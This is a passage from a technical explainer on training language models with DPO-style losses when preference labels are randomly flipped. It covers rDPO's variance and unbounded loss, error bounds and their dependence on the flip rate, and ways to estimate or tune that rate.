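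Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. They argue that it still moves faster in the right direction on average, because fewer than half the labels are flipped. The averages at the start of training, when every margin is zero, support this. With noisy labels, rDPO's average push towards the response that the annotator preferred is 0.50 per label, the same as DPO's with clean labels. With the same noisy labels, DPO's average push is 0.30 and cDPO's is 0.18.

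This early advantage is only a difference in scale. When all margins are zero, every label has the same weight, so the rDPO gradient is 1.67 times the DPO gradient, and DPO would take the same first step with a learning rate 1.67 times as high. The two methods start to move in different directions only once the margins have grown. For a pair with one clearly better response, DPO's average gradient then falls to zero before the margin reaches the clean log-odds, while rDPO's keeps increasing the margin until it gets there.

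### The variance that the correction adds

A loss can be right on average and still vary widely from one label to the next. Chowdhury and colleagues compute the variance that flips cause, with the clean label held fixed, for the rDPO loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε. It is

ε(1 − ε)[L(z) − L(−z)]².

Because L(−z) = L(z) + z, the variance of the rDPO loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε is ε(1 − ε)z². They correctly observe that this variance stays below a constant if the policy's scores are bounded, and that the multiplication doesn't change which policy minimises the loss. But the multiplication also shrinks the part of the loss that carries the preference. Without it, the variance is ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)², which grows without bound as ε approaches 1/2. In the running example, at the correct margin, the loss is −0.63 for a correctly recorded vote for A and 3.03 for a flipped one. Their average, with weights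 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.105, the clean DPO loss for a vote for A.

For training, the variation in the gradient matters more. A correct label and a flipped one push the same margin in opposite directions, and the gap between the two pushes is always c = 1/(1 − 2ε), whatever the margin. The standard deviation of one label's push, from flips alone, is therefore c√(ε(1 − ε)):

| Flip rate ε | Lower limit of a label's weight | Standard deviation of one label's push |
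|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| 0.45 | 4.50 | 4.97 |

The average push is σ(−z), which is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the policy learns. At ε = 0.4, the fluctuations are already about five times as large as the average push at the first step. They average out over many labels, so the unbiased loss replaces the bias of plain DPO, which remains however much data there is, with an error that shrinks with more data.

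Multiplied by 1 − 2ε, the loss equals (1 − 2ε)L(z) − εz. As ε approaches 1/2, this version stays finite, but the first term disappears and leaves the straight line −z/2. Every label then pushes with the same weight, regardless of what the policy predicts. The loss no longer has a term that stops a margin at the right size, so it can only move margins towards whichever response has more recorded votes. Patrini and colleagues mention that a linear loss is its own noise-corrected version, so it needs no flip rate.

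### Pairs with a single label

DPO also pushes the margin of a pair labelled once towards infinity, but the push weakens as the margin grows. At a margin of 10, the DPO weight is about 0.00005, while the rDPO weight is still 0.33 and stays above 0.33 however large the margin gets. The rDPO loss is −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −33 at a margin of 100, and it has no lower limit. A network flexible enough to set one pair's margin separately can therefore keep lowering its training loss by increasing that margin alone. It would do so mainly by driving the recorded loser's probability towards zero, since the recorded winner's probability can't rise above 1. If the label was flipped, the recorded loser is the better response.

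Collecting a few more labels per pair reduces this danger but does not remove it. If a share s of the labels on a pair favour A, the average target is (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, this exceeds 1 whenever more than 80% of the labels favour A, and the loss then has no lower limit. With ten labels on the running example's pair, nine or ten of them favour A about 22% of the time. In those samples, the noisy-label likelihood is also best at an infinite margin, but its loss is bounded below and its gradient shrinks toward zero as the margin grows.

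The theory avoids this problem through its assumptions. Natarajan and colleagues state their result for bounded loss functions, and the logistic loss is bounded only if the margins are. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the parameter vector has length at most B and that the scores from which the policy computes its probabilities have absolute value at most α₀. No margin can then exceed 4βα₀. This guarantees that a minimum exists, but a pair with its own margin and a single label still ends up at the limit, so its final margin depends on B and α₀ rather than on the strength of the preference. Yang and colleagues assume that training stays within a fixed distance of the reference policy. They justify this by noting that training starts there and runs for a limited time. This is closer to how people train language models, but the correction then depends on when training stops.

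In image classification, *SIGUA* (2018) reports that backward correction leads to negative losses and overfitting in deep networks. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) leaves backward correction out of its main analysis for the same reason, calling it "prone to optimization collapse". It also finds that forward correction, the classification counterpart of the noisy-label likelihood, overfits. Even with the exact flip probabilities, accuracy peaks early and eventually falls back to that of an uncorrected model. The forward-corrected loss has a lower limit, so having such a limit is not enough to prevent memorising.

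*SIGUA* proposes a version of backward correction that keeps the loss from going negative. For rDPO, cutting off each label's loss at zero would be a mistake, because the cancellation depends on negative values. At ε = 0.2, a label's loss turns negative once its margin passes 0.97. With the cutoff, votes for A would stop raising the margin at that point, and the running example would settle at 0.97 instead of 2.20, below plain DPO's 1.05. Applying the cutoff to the average loss of a large batch would do less damage, since that average is positive at the correct margin.

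Patrini and colleagues also suggest mixing the noise matrix with the identity matrix, which represents labels without noise, when the noise matrix is hard to invert reliably. For preference pairs, this is the same as using a smaller ε. An equal mixture lowers ε from 0.2 to 0.1 and the reward per unit of margin from 0.33 to 0.125. The loss is still unbounded but pushes less strongly on a memorised pair, and some of the bias from the flips returns.

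### Other losses and preference models

The proof works for any L, so Chowdhury and colleagues can extend the correction beyond DPO. The most direct extension is to the separate reward model of standard RLHF. They replace z with the difference between the two predicted rewards, train the reward model on the corrected loss, and then optimise the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The linear term is the same as before, so the predicted rewards can also diverge to infinity on pairs with one label.

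Other losses keep the right average but can behave quite differently:

- **IPO.** The squared loss (z − 1/2)² becomes, up to a constant, (z − c/2)². At ε = 0.2 each label pulls its margin towards 0.83 instead of 0.5. The corrected loss is convex and has a finite minimum even for a single label, so IPO escapes the problem that rDPO has.
- **SLiC.** This method uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. Stempfel and Ralaivola showed in 2009 that the corrected hinge loss is not convex in general. Natarajan and colleagues prove guarantees for minimising the largest convex function that lies below the total loss, but say that this function is difficult to compute in general.
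- **Probit.** Here the normal distribution's cumulative curve replaces the sigmoid in the preference model. The difference L(−z) − L(z) then grows roughly as z²/2 instead of z, so on a pair with one label the corrected loss falls faster and faster as the margin grows.

The last extension is to the Plackett-Luce model, which covers rankings of K responses instead of pairs. The noise replaces the true ranking with a random other one with probability ε, and all N − 1 other rankings are equally likely. The corrected loss is

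[(N − 1 − ε)L(recorded ranking) − ε × (sum of L over all other rankings)]/[(1 − ε)N − 1].

With two responses, N = 2 and this is the rDPO loss. With four responses the sum has 23 terms, and with eight it has 40,319, so computing it term by term is practical only for short rankings.

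## How does the error bound grow with the flip rate?

The rDPO loss is correct on average, but a policy trained on a finite dataset still misses its target. For policies that are linear in their parameters, this error is at most of order c·√(d/n), where c = 1/(1 − 2ε) is the noise factor, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labelled pairs. The error still shrinks to zero as n grows, but the bound is c times as large as with clean labels. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, c is 1.67, and making up for that takes at least 2.8 times as much data, with more needed when preferences are strong.

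### The bound on the parameters

Chowdhury and colleagues prove their main results for log-linear policies, with d fixed features φ(x, y) and trainable weights θ. A language model fits this description if everything below its last layer stays frozen. The margin of pair i is then

z_i = β(θ − θ_ref)·v_i,

where v_i is the recorded winner's feature vector minus the other response's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the parameters satisfies

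‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ [C/(γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) + C′B√λ.

- θ̂ minimises the rDPO loss on the flipped labels. θ* belongs to π*, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward, which has to be log-linear itself.
- ‖u‖² is the average of (u·v_i)² over the dataset, plus λ times the squared length of u.
- γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over all the margins that the policy can produce. If no margin exceeds 2.20, γ is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
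- B is the greatest length allowed for θ, and C and C′ are constants that don't depend on the problem.
- λ is a small number that keeps the norm positive in directions where the data don't vary. It can be zero if the data vary in every direction.

When λ = 0, β‖θ̂ − θ*‖ is the root-mean-square error of the margins on the training pairs. The theorem therefore bounds this error by a term of order (c/γ)√(d/n), so four times as much data halves the bound.

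### Where the noise factor comes from

To prove the bound, Chowdhury and colleagues compare how far random labels pull the parameters away from θ* with how strongly the loss pulls them back. They first drop the division by 1 − 2ε from the rDPO loss, which does not change its minimiser.

At the correct margins, the pushes from recorded votes cancel on average for every pair, as in the running example. The gradient at θ* is therefore an average of n independent terms, each with mean zero and a push of at most 1. A standard concentration inequality limits its size to order √(d/n).

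The curvature of the loss limits the error. The DPO loss has curvature σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) in each margin, which is at least γ, and dropping the division reduces this lower bound to (1 − 2ε)γ. Because θ̂ has a loss no higher than θ*, the curvature times the squared error can't exceed the gradient times the error, up to a factor of two. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives an error of order √(d/n)/(γ(1 − 2ε)). If the division stays in the loss, the curvature is the same as for DPO but the gradient varies c times as much, so the bound is the same.

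For neural networks the theorem has two more terms. The last part of the bound becomes

C′B√(λ + α₂/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B),

where α₁ limits how fast the network's scores change with its parameters, and α₂ limits how fast those rates of change vary themselves. A log-linear policy has α₂ = 0. For a network α₂ is positive, and neither new term contains n, so the bound levels off above zero however much data there is.

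The extra terms arise because a network's margins are curved functions of its parameters, and this can cancel some of the curvature of the loss. The proof assumes the worst-case cancellation on every pair. Most of the cancellation disappears at θ*, where the pushes average to zero, but the proof requires a lower limit on the curvature everywhere between θ̂ and θ*. The extra terms therefore reflect a weakness of the proof and don't show that rDPO has a permanent bias on networks. They do leave the theorem with little content for networks. Two parameter vectors of length at most B are never more than 4α₁B apart in this norm (with λ = 0), so the bound adds information only if α₂B is small compared with α₁, which means the network is nearly linear over the whole range of allowed parameters. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that their reward guarantee extends to neural policies with suitable changes,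 but any such extension would also contain these terms.

### From parameters to reward

A second theorem turns the parameter error into a suboptimality gap, the expected true reward of π* minus that of the learned policy:

gap ≤ r_max · √(κ/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖,

where r_max is the largest possible reward. The argument has three steps:

1. The expected rewards of two policies differ by at most r_max times their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of responses.
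2. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence.
3. For log-linear policies, the KL divergence is half the variance of (θ̂ − θ*)·φ over responses from a policy between the two.

The last step has a coverage problem because the dataset shows how (θ̂ − θ*)·φ varies over responses from the reference policy, but the gap depends on responses from other policies. The coverage number κ is the largest ratio of the variance under another policy to the variance under the reference policy, over all directions in feature space and all policies in the class. If κ = 100, an error can be ten times as large on the trained policy's responses as on the training pairs. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, κ can be as low as order d when the reference policy spreads its responses evenly over the features.

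Combining the two theorems gives, up to constants and logarithms,

gap ≲ √κ · [c/(γβ)] · √(d/n) + √κ · (d/n)^(1/4).

The second term shrinks more slowly than the first: halving it takes 16 times as much data, rather than four times. Flips don't cause this term, since it doesn't contain ε. It comes from λ, which in this theorem must be large enough to cover the difference between the sample and population feature covariances. The proof bounds that difference at order √(d/n), so λ has that order too, and the second term, B√λ, shrinks as n^(-1/4). If the sample covariance is invertible, λ can be zero and the second term disappears.

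### A faster rate for the same estimator

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues removed the slow term from the error bound without changing the estimator. The margin of a log-linear policy is linear in θ, so DPO is a logistic regression with features v_i and coefficients β(θ* − θ_ref). RLHF with a linear reward is the same regression with the reward's coefficients instead, so one error bound for logistic regression applies to both.

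To get from that bound to the reward, they compare the sample and population covariances by their ratio instead of their difference. Once λ is of order (d/n)·log n, the sample covariance plus λ lies between one third and five thirds of the population covariance plus λ in every direction. This λ is much smaller than √(d/n), and B√λ is now of order √(d/n) up to a logarithmic factor. The whole gap is of order √κ·(c/γ)·√(d/n). When a dataset grows from 10,000 to 160,000 pairs, the old rate of n^(−1/4) halves the bound, and the new rate of n^(−1/2) cuts it to a quarter.

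Invertibility would also have given the faster rate, but it can require a lot of data. Zhou and colleagues guarantee it with the condition n ≥ 8·log(d/δ)/ξ, where ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the population covariance. With features scaled to length 1, ξ is at most 1/d, so for d = 4,096 and δ = 0.05 the condition requires at least 370,000 pairs.

### Why no loss can remove the noise factor

Random flips have a use in privacy. In randomised response, a survey technique that Warner proposed in 1965, people reverse their own answers with a known probability before handing them in, so a recorded answer never proves what its author thinks. For a privacy budget b, the flip rate is

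ε = 1/(1 + e^b),

and each recorded label is at most e^b times as likely under one true answer as under the other. A flip rate of 0.2 corresponds to e^b = 4, or b = 1.39. The noise factor becomes c = (e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1). The resulting data are the same as data with accidental flips, so theorems about one apply to the other, as Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, point out.

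This link supplies a lower bound. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, prove that every estimator working from such labels has an expected squared error, in the norm used above, of at least order

d/n + d/((e^b − 1)²n).

Since e^b − 1 = (1 − 2ε)/ε, this equals (d/n)(1 + ε²c²).

The proof uses Fano's lemma. It takes a set of parameter vectors, exponentially many in d, that are all at least some distance apart. If they all produce nearly the same distribution of labels, no method can reliably tell which one generated the data, and the typical error is at least of the order of that distance. Flips multiply the difference between any two preference probabilities by 1 − 2ε, so the vectors can be further apart and still be hard to tell apart from the labels.

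The square of the upper bound grows as c², which is at most five times 1 + ε²c². The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to a constant and the factor γ, and no choice of loss can avoid an error that grows in proportion to c as ε approaches 1/2. Randomising each label differently wouldn't help either, because the lower bound covers every mechanism with the same privacy guarantee.

The lower bound is weak at moderate flip rates: at ε = 0.2, 1 + ε²c² is only 1.11, while c² is 2.78. Zhou and colleagues therefore express confidence that the factor c is tight only for budgets up to 1, which means flip rates of 0.27 or more. The lower bound is also on parameter error, and a policy with somewhat wrong parameters may lose little reward.

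The noisy-label likelihood reaches the same rate as rDPO, although this took longer to prove. In the 2023 paper, Chowdhury and colleagues could bound its error only for flip rates below 1/(1 + e^(2LB)), where L is the greatest length of a feature vector. With LB = 1, that means ε below 0.12. Above this threshold, their proof could not guarantee enough curvature, so they developed the corrected loss that later became rDPO. Weng and colleagues show that the correction is not needed to reach this rate. The intuition is that maximum likelihood estimates the noisy probability p̃ as accurately as any other probability, and an error in p̃ becomes an error c times as large in p. The squared error therefore grows by a factor of c² for every ε below 1/2, and the result does not require convexity. It does assume that training finds the lowest point of the loss, which local minima can prevent.

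### How much more data flips require

For a target gap Δ and an invertible sample covariance, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound asks for a number of pairs of order

n = κd/(Δ²γ²β²(1 − 2ε)²).

Setting ε = 0 gives the number of samples plain DPO needs on clean labels. From the ratio of the two numbers, the paper concludes that rDPO needs roughly c² times as many.

This compares two upper bounds, and the clean one is often too pessimistic. For a single pair with many labels, Fisher information gives the real ratio. It measures how precisely one label determines the margin. A clean label carries information p(1 − p), and a flipped one carries (1 − 2ε)²p²(1 − p)²/(p̃(1 − p̃)). The number of flipped labels worth one clean label is therefore

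c² · p̃(1 − p̃)/(p(1 − p)).

| Flip rate ε | c | c², exact for p = 0.5 | Multiplier at p = 0.9 | Multiplier at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 | 134 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 68 | 607 |

Flips always move p̃ closer to 1/2 than p, so the multiplier is never below c². It is much higher for strong preferences. Clean labels on a 99/1 pair are almost all the same, so their recorded share barely varies from sample to sample, but flips at ε = 0.2 turn the labels into a 79/21 split, whose share varies much more.

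For a single pair, rDPO and the noisy-label likelihood give the same estimate. When pairs share parameters, the estimates differ and rDPO can need more data. Suppose three responses have equally spaced rewards, and the only parameter is the spacing, whose true value is 2.20. Half the labels compare neighbouring responses and half compare the best response with the worst. In large samples at ε = 0.2, the noisy-label likelihood needs 8.4 times as many labels as DPO would need with clean data, and rDPO needs 17 times as many. The comparison of best and worst is so lopsided that its labels carry little information about the spacing once some are flipped. The noisy-label likelihood gives these labels little weight, but their noise still enters rDPO's estimate. Both errors are of order c·√(d/n), so that expression doesn't show the difference.

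Even so, the correction reduces error with fairly few labels if the aim is to estimate a preference probability. In the running example, plain DPO's estimate settles at 0.74, and more data can't remove the error of 0.16. The corrected estimate is right on average but varies c times as much. Its mean squared error is lower than plain DPO's from 14 labels on. For a 60/40 pair at the same flip rate, plain DPO's bias is only 0.04, so the correction needs about 274 labels to reach a lower mean squared error.

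### Constants that matter more than the flips

The sigmoid's smallest slope, γ, can affect the bound more than ε does. If the strongest preference in the data is 99/1 instead of 90/10, γ falls from 0.09 to 0.0099. The required n is proportional to 1/γ², so it rises 83-fold, compared with 25-fold for a flip rate of 0.4. In terms of rewards, 1/γ grows like e^(r_max). Zhou and colleagues find this factor in nearly all existing bounds for RLHF and trace it to the flat ends of the sigmoid.

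The bound's 1/γ² dependence is more realistic when labels are flipped. For one pair, going from a 90/10 preference to 99/1 raises the bound's estimate of the number of labels needed for a given margin error 83-fold. The actual increase is ninefold with clean labels and 70-fold with flips at ε = 0.2. The extra precision may matter little, since a policy that mistakes a 99/1 preference for a 98/2 one will usually lose little reward. The 2023 paper lists a milder dependence on the reward range as an open problem.

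With d = 4,096, κ = d, γ = 0.09, β = 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1, and a target gap of 0.1, the formula requires about 20 trillion pairs even with clean labels, before any constants. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error scales with n and ε, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

DPO needs broader data coverage than some forms of RLHF. Its κ is a maximum over all policies in the class, because nothing in the loss keeps the policy away from responses that the data barely cover. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that standard DPO needs this kind of condition. They also analyse a pessimistic version of RLHF, which considers every reward function compatible with the data and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward, measured relative to a reference policy. Its bound requires good coverage only of the policy that the learned policy is compared with. In the earlier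 example, where a single comparison made a worthless third option look infinitely good, a pessimistic learner would choose the option with a thousand comparisons behind it.

However, this advantage comes from pessimism, not from having a separate reward model. If RLHF simply maximises the estimated reward, Zhou and colleagues' guarantee again requires data that vary in every direction. Flips also make pessimism more conservative, because the set of plausible rewards has to be c times as wide.

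### Bounds for general policy classes

Recent work brings this pessimism into DPO without assuming a linear model. It builds on χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that replaces log u, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), with u + log u. The extra u makes large departures from the reference policy count for more. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response keeps its reference probability. To give a second response a margin of 1 over the first, DPO must multiply the second's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, while χPO needs a factor of only about 9. An overestimated reward therefore shifts far less probability under χPO, and the data need to cover only the best policy for a guarantee to hold.

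Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, combine this with a squared loss on probabilities:

loss = [2σ(z) − 1 − c·s]²,

where z is here the χPO margin of a fixed response in the pair, and s is 1 if that response is the recorded winner and −1 if it isn't. Up to a factor of 4, this is the squared distance between σ(z) and rDPO's corrected targets, 1.33 and −0.33 at ε = 0.2. Unlike the rDPO loss, it can't fall without limit, because σ(z) stays between 0 and 1. The suboptimality gap is of order

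κ(π*) · c · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and κ(π*) measures coverage of π* alone. There is no leftover term like the one in the rDPO theorem for neural policies, so the gap goes to zero for any finite class that contains the best policy, networks included.

Weng and colleagues get the same rate by using the noisy-label likelihood in χPO. They also analyze online training, where the policy generates new pairs in each of T rounds and is trained on randomly flipped labels for them. The error is then of order c/√T, up to logarithmic factors, times a coefficient that depends on the policy class rather than on how well an existing dataset covers the best policy.

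For real networks, these bounds too are informative only about scaling. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has log|Π| of up to 11 billion, so with 100,000 pairs the square root is about 330, far above any sensible range of rewards. The guarantees also apply only to the exact minimiser of the loss, which ordinary training may not find.

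## What happens when the flip rate is unknown or guessed wrong?

The error bounds assume that the flip rate ε is known, but in practice it is usually a guess. If the guess is too low, some of the bias remains, and if it is too high, the margins can grow without bound. It is rarely possible to tell from the noisy labels alone which guess is right. The noise rates that papers quote for real datasets, often 20% to 40%, are also a poor guide because they mostly measure disagreement rather than flips.

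### A low guess is safer than a high one

Let e be the assumed rate and ε the true one. With unlimited data, rDPO trains each pair towards the target (p̃ − e)/(1 − 2e). Because p̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2), this means

target − 1/2 = [(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e)] · (p − 1/2).

A wrong rate therefore multiplies every preference's distance from 1/2 by the same factor. The factor is positive when both rates are below 1/2, so each pair keeps its order, but the strength is right only if e = ε. With a true rate of 0.2, the targets are:

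| Assumed rate e | Clean preference 0.60 | Clean preference 0.90 | Clean preference 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

No finite margin can reach a target of 1 or more. In the running example, the target reaches 1 at e = 0.26. At e = 0.3, the average push towards A is 1.10 − σ(z), which stays above 0.10 however large the margin gets. The threshold for any pair is 1 − p̃, the recorded share of the less popular response, which is only (1 − 2ε)(1 − p) above the true rate. For the 99/1 pair, with a true rate of 0.2, that gap is 0.006, so even a guess of 0.21 is too high.

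The noisy-label likelihood has the same targets and threshold, but its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. cDPO's margins stay finite for any e above zero, so guessing e too high only weakens the learned preference further.

Guessing low is much less harmful than guessing high. rDPO then behaves like plain DPO on data with a flip rate of (ε − e)/(1 − 2e), which is 12.5% for an assumed rate of e = 0.1 and a true rate of ε = 0.2. In the large-data limit, the result is always between plain DPO and the full correction. A low guess also adds less variance than the full correction, which can outweigh the bias when there are few labels. If the running example's pair has ten labels, an assumed rate of about 0.10, half the true rate, minimizes the mean squared error of the estimated preference. With 100 labels, the rate that minimizes it is 0.19.

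Shared parameters reduce the effect of guessing too high a flip rate, because weak preferences limit the margins on strong ones. Suppose a single weight gives the same margin to a 60/40 pair and a 90/10 pair, and both pairs appear equally often in the data. At e = 0.3, the average target is 0.875, so the margin stays finite. Early stopping also keeps margins finite, so in a real training run a slightly high guess may produce nothing worse than an overconfident policy.

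The error bound changes too. In Chowdhury and colleagues' proof, the pushes at the correct parameters average to zero. With a wrong rate they are off by up to |e − ε|, and repeating the argument adds a term of order

|e − ε|/(γβ(1 − 2e))

to the parameter error. This term doesn't contain n. The random part of the error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so a mistake of 0.05 in the rate starts to dominate at roughly n = 400d, ignoring constants. For d = 4,096 that is 1.6 million pairs. On smaller datasets, moderate mistakes in e matter less than the shortage of labels.

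### What the noisy labels reveal about the rate

A single pair isn't enough to determine the flip rate ε, however many labels it has. A recorded share p̃ of 0.74 fits a clean preference of 0.74 with no flips, 0.80 with ε = 0.1, 0.90 with ε = 0.2, or unanimous annotators with ε = 0.26. The noisy-label negative log-likelihood has the same minimum, 0.573, for every assumed rate from 0 to 0.26. The pair gives only an upper limit on ε, which is 1 − p̃. In a larger dataset, the pair with the most lopsided labels gives the tightest limit.

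One flip rate is enough for preference pairs, but some papers use more flexible models. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, derives its weights for a model with separate flip rates in the two directions. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), which studies losses that don't require a flip rate, shows that the single rate is an average of these two.

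To estimate that single rate, we need some information beyond the recorded share of one pair.

**Pairs with a certain answer.** If every careful annotator would prefer A, then p = 1 and the share of labels for B estimates the flip rate ε. A project can mix such pairs in with the ordinary ones. With 1,000 labels on them and ε = 0.2, the standard error is 0.013. The method assumes that the answers really are certain and that annotators slip as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. If careful annotators would actually prefer B 5% of the time, the estimate is about 0.23, which is too high, and overestimating ε is the dangerous direction.

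**Repeated labels.** Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates true answers and annotators' error rates together from several labels per question. It assumes that each question has one true answer, so it counts all disagreement as error. In the running example, two annotators agree 61.5% of the time. Treating all their disagreement as error gives ε = 0.26, which is again too high.

Asking the same person twice helps more. If each annotator has a stable preference and slips independently each time, the two answers differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), or 32% at ε = 0.2, whatever other annotators think. But people may not be that stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be reasonable because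 the prompts weren't identical, but it would be a mistake to treat every change of mind as a slip.

Many datasets have no repeated labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models how reliably users compare responses from two different language models, using an asymmetry between the models in place of repeated labels.

**Consistency across three responses.** Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with a recorded share of 0.74. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a different recorded share for A over C depending on the flip rate:

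| Flip rate ε | Clean preference in the first two pairs | Recorded share for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.890 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.853 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.793 |
| 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.740 |

If the third pair comes in at 0.853, the flip rate must be 0.1. There is also a direct formula. Let m = 2p̃ − 1 be the winner's recorded lead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the clean lead 2p − 1 equals tanh(d/2) for a reward difference d, and flips multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The addition formula for tanh then gives

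(1 − 2ε)² = m_AB · m_BC · m_AC/(m_AB + m_BC − m_AC).

With leads of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.706, the right-hand side is 0.64, so 1 − 2ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.1.

Estimating the flip rate ε from three pairs requires a lot of data and strong preferences. A standard error of 0.01 on ε takes about 7,900 labels on each of the three pairs, compared with 900 labels in total on pairs where the answer is certain. If the clean preferences for A over B and B over C are both 60/40 and ε = 0.1, the recorded share for A over C is 0.654, almost the same as the 0.656 that a model without flips predicts from the other two pairs.

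The bigger weakness is that the Bradley-Terry model has to be exactly right. Suppose nobody makes a mistake, but half the annotators are indifferent between the three responses and choose at random, while the other half follow a Bradley-Terry model. The formula then gives ε = 0.25, because these labels have exactly the same distribution as labels from the Bradley-Terry annotators alone with 25% of them flipped. No amount of data can distinguish indifference from error in this case.

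### Learning the rate during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the flip rate and the policy together. It starts from the noisy-label likelihood and alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each label is correct under the current policy and flip rate, which is the target in the noisy-label loss. The second trains the policy with these probabilities as soft labels and sets the new flip rate to one minus their average. The method can estimate a separate rate for each annotator or one rate for the whole dataset.

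By their theorem, the estimated rate converges to the true one from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1 if the policy already predicts the clean preferences perfectly and these are not all 50/50. This condition is strong, since anyone who knew the clean preferences would not need the correction. In the running example, knowing that p = 0.9 and p̃ = 0.74 gives ε = 0.16/0.8 = 0.2 by arithmetic.

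Without that knowledge, the result depends on where training starts. For the running example's pair alone, with its own margin and an even starting preference, the alternating steps settle at a flip rate of about 0.08 and a preference of 0.79 if the initial guess is ε = 0.1. If the guess is 0.25, they settle at about 0.14 and 0.83. Both solutions fit the recorded 0.74 perfectly, but neither is correct. A language model that shares parameters across many pairs has less freedom because one set of rewards has to fit all of them, as in the example with three responses. How accurately this constraint determines the flip rate depends on how closely the model's assumptions match real preferences.

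Cao and colleagues tested the estimates by flipping labels in copies of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. The estimated reliability closely followed the true reliability, both for a single annotator and for two annotators with different flip rates. They designed this test to match the theorem's assumption of a well-calibrated policy, so it is weaker evidence about cases where the policy starts out wrong. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat incorrect labels as reliable.

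The starting value also affected the trained policy. With an initial reliability of 0.9 (a flip rate of 0.1), the policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. With initial reliabilities of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55, the win rate was about 31%. Cao and colleagues report that the learned reliabilities stayed stable across the settings they tried.

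### Tuning the rate on held-out labels

A simpler approach is to try several rates and keep the one that works best. Luo and colleagues choose the constants of the methods they compare, including the flip rate of rDPO and cDPO, from grids of three to seven values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise.

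Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic's HH dataset, which compares chatbot replies on helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, where accuracy is how often the policy's implicit reward agreed with the recorded label. They didn't try a rate below 0.1, which might have done better.

The test labels contain flips too, but the better policy still scores higher on them. A policy that agrees with a share a of the clean labels agrees with a share ε + (1 − 2ε)a of the noisy ones. At ε = 0.2, clean accuracies of 0.75 and 0.80 become 0.65 and 0.68, so it takes more test data to detect the difference.

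However, accuracy depends only on how the model orders the responses, and in the large-data limit every assumed rate below the divergence threshold produces the same order for a single pair. The rate with the best accuracy is therefore the one that happened to train best on a limited dataset, and that rate may be far from ε. Assuming a rate below the true one can make sense, as the ten-label example showed.

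Tuning on a held-out loss is worse than tuning on accuracy. The ordinary DPO loss on flipped labels favours e = 0, because it is lowest for a policy that predicts the flipped frequencies (0.74 in the running example). Scoring each candidate by the rDPO loss at its own assumed rate always selects the highest rate tried, because the lowest achievable loss falls as the assumed rate rises. It is 0.57 at e = 0, 0.50 at e = 0.1, 0.33 at the correct e = 0.2 and 0.10 at e = 0.25, and past 0.26 the loss has no lower limit. A held-out set with clean labels would solve the problem, because the DPO loss on clean labels is lowest when the policy predicts 0.9.

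### What the published noise rates count

Im and Li's figure of more than 25% noise in the HH data comes from two papers that measured different things. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels with eight reward models that score well on a public benchmark. On 7.1% of the pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the label, and on another 18.7% only one to three did, which adds up to 25.8%, the "over 25%" figure.

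Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the HH data. For about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. The labels that the scores contradict most strongly look suspicious. In the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs where the rejected response outscored the chosen one by the most, compared with 96% of the 500 where the chosen response led by the most.

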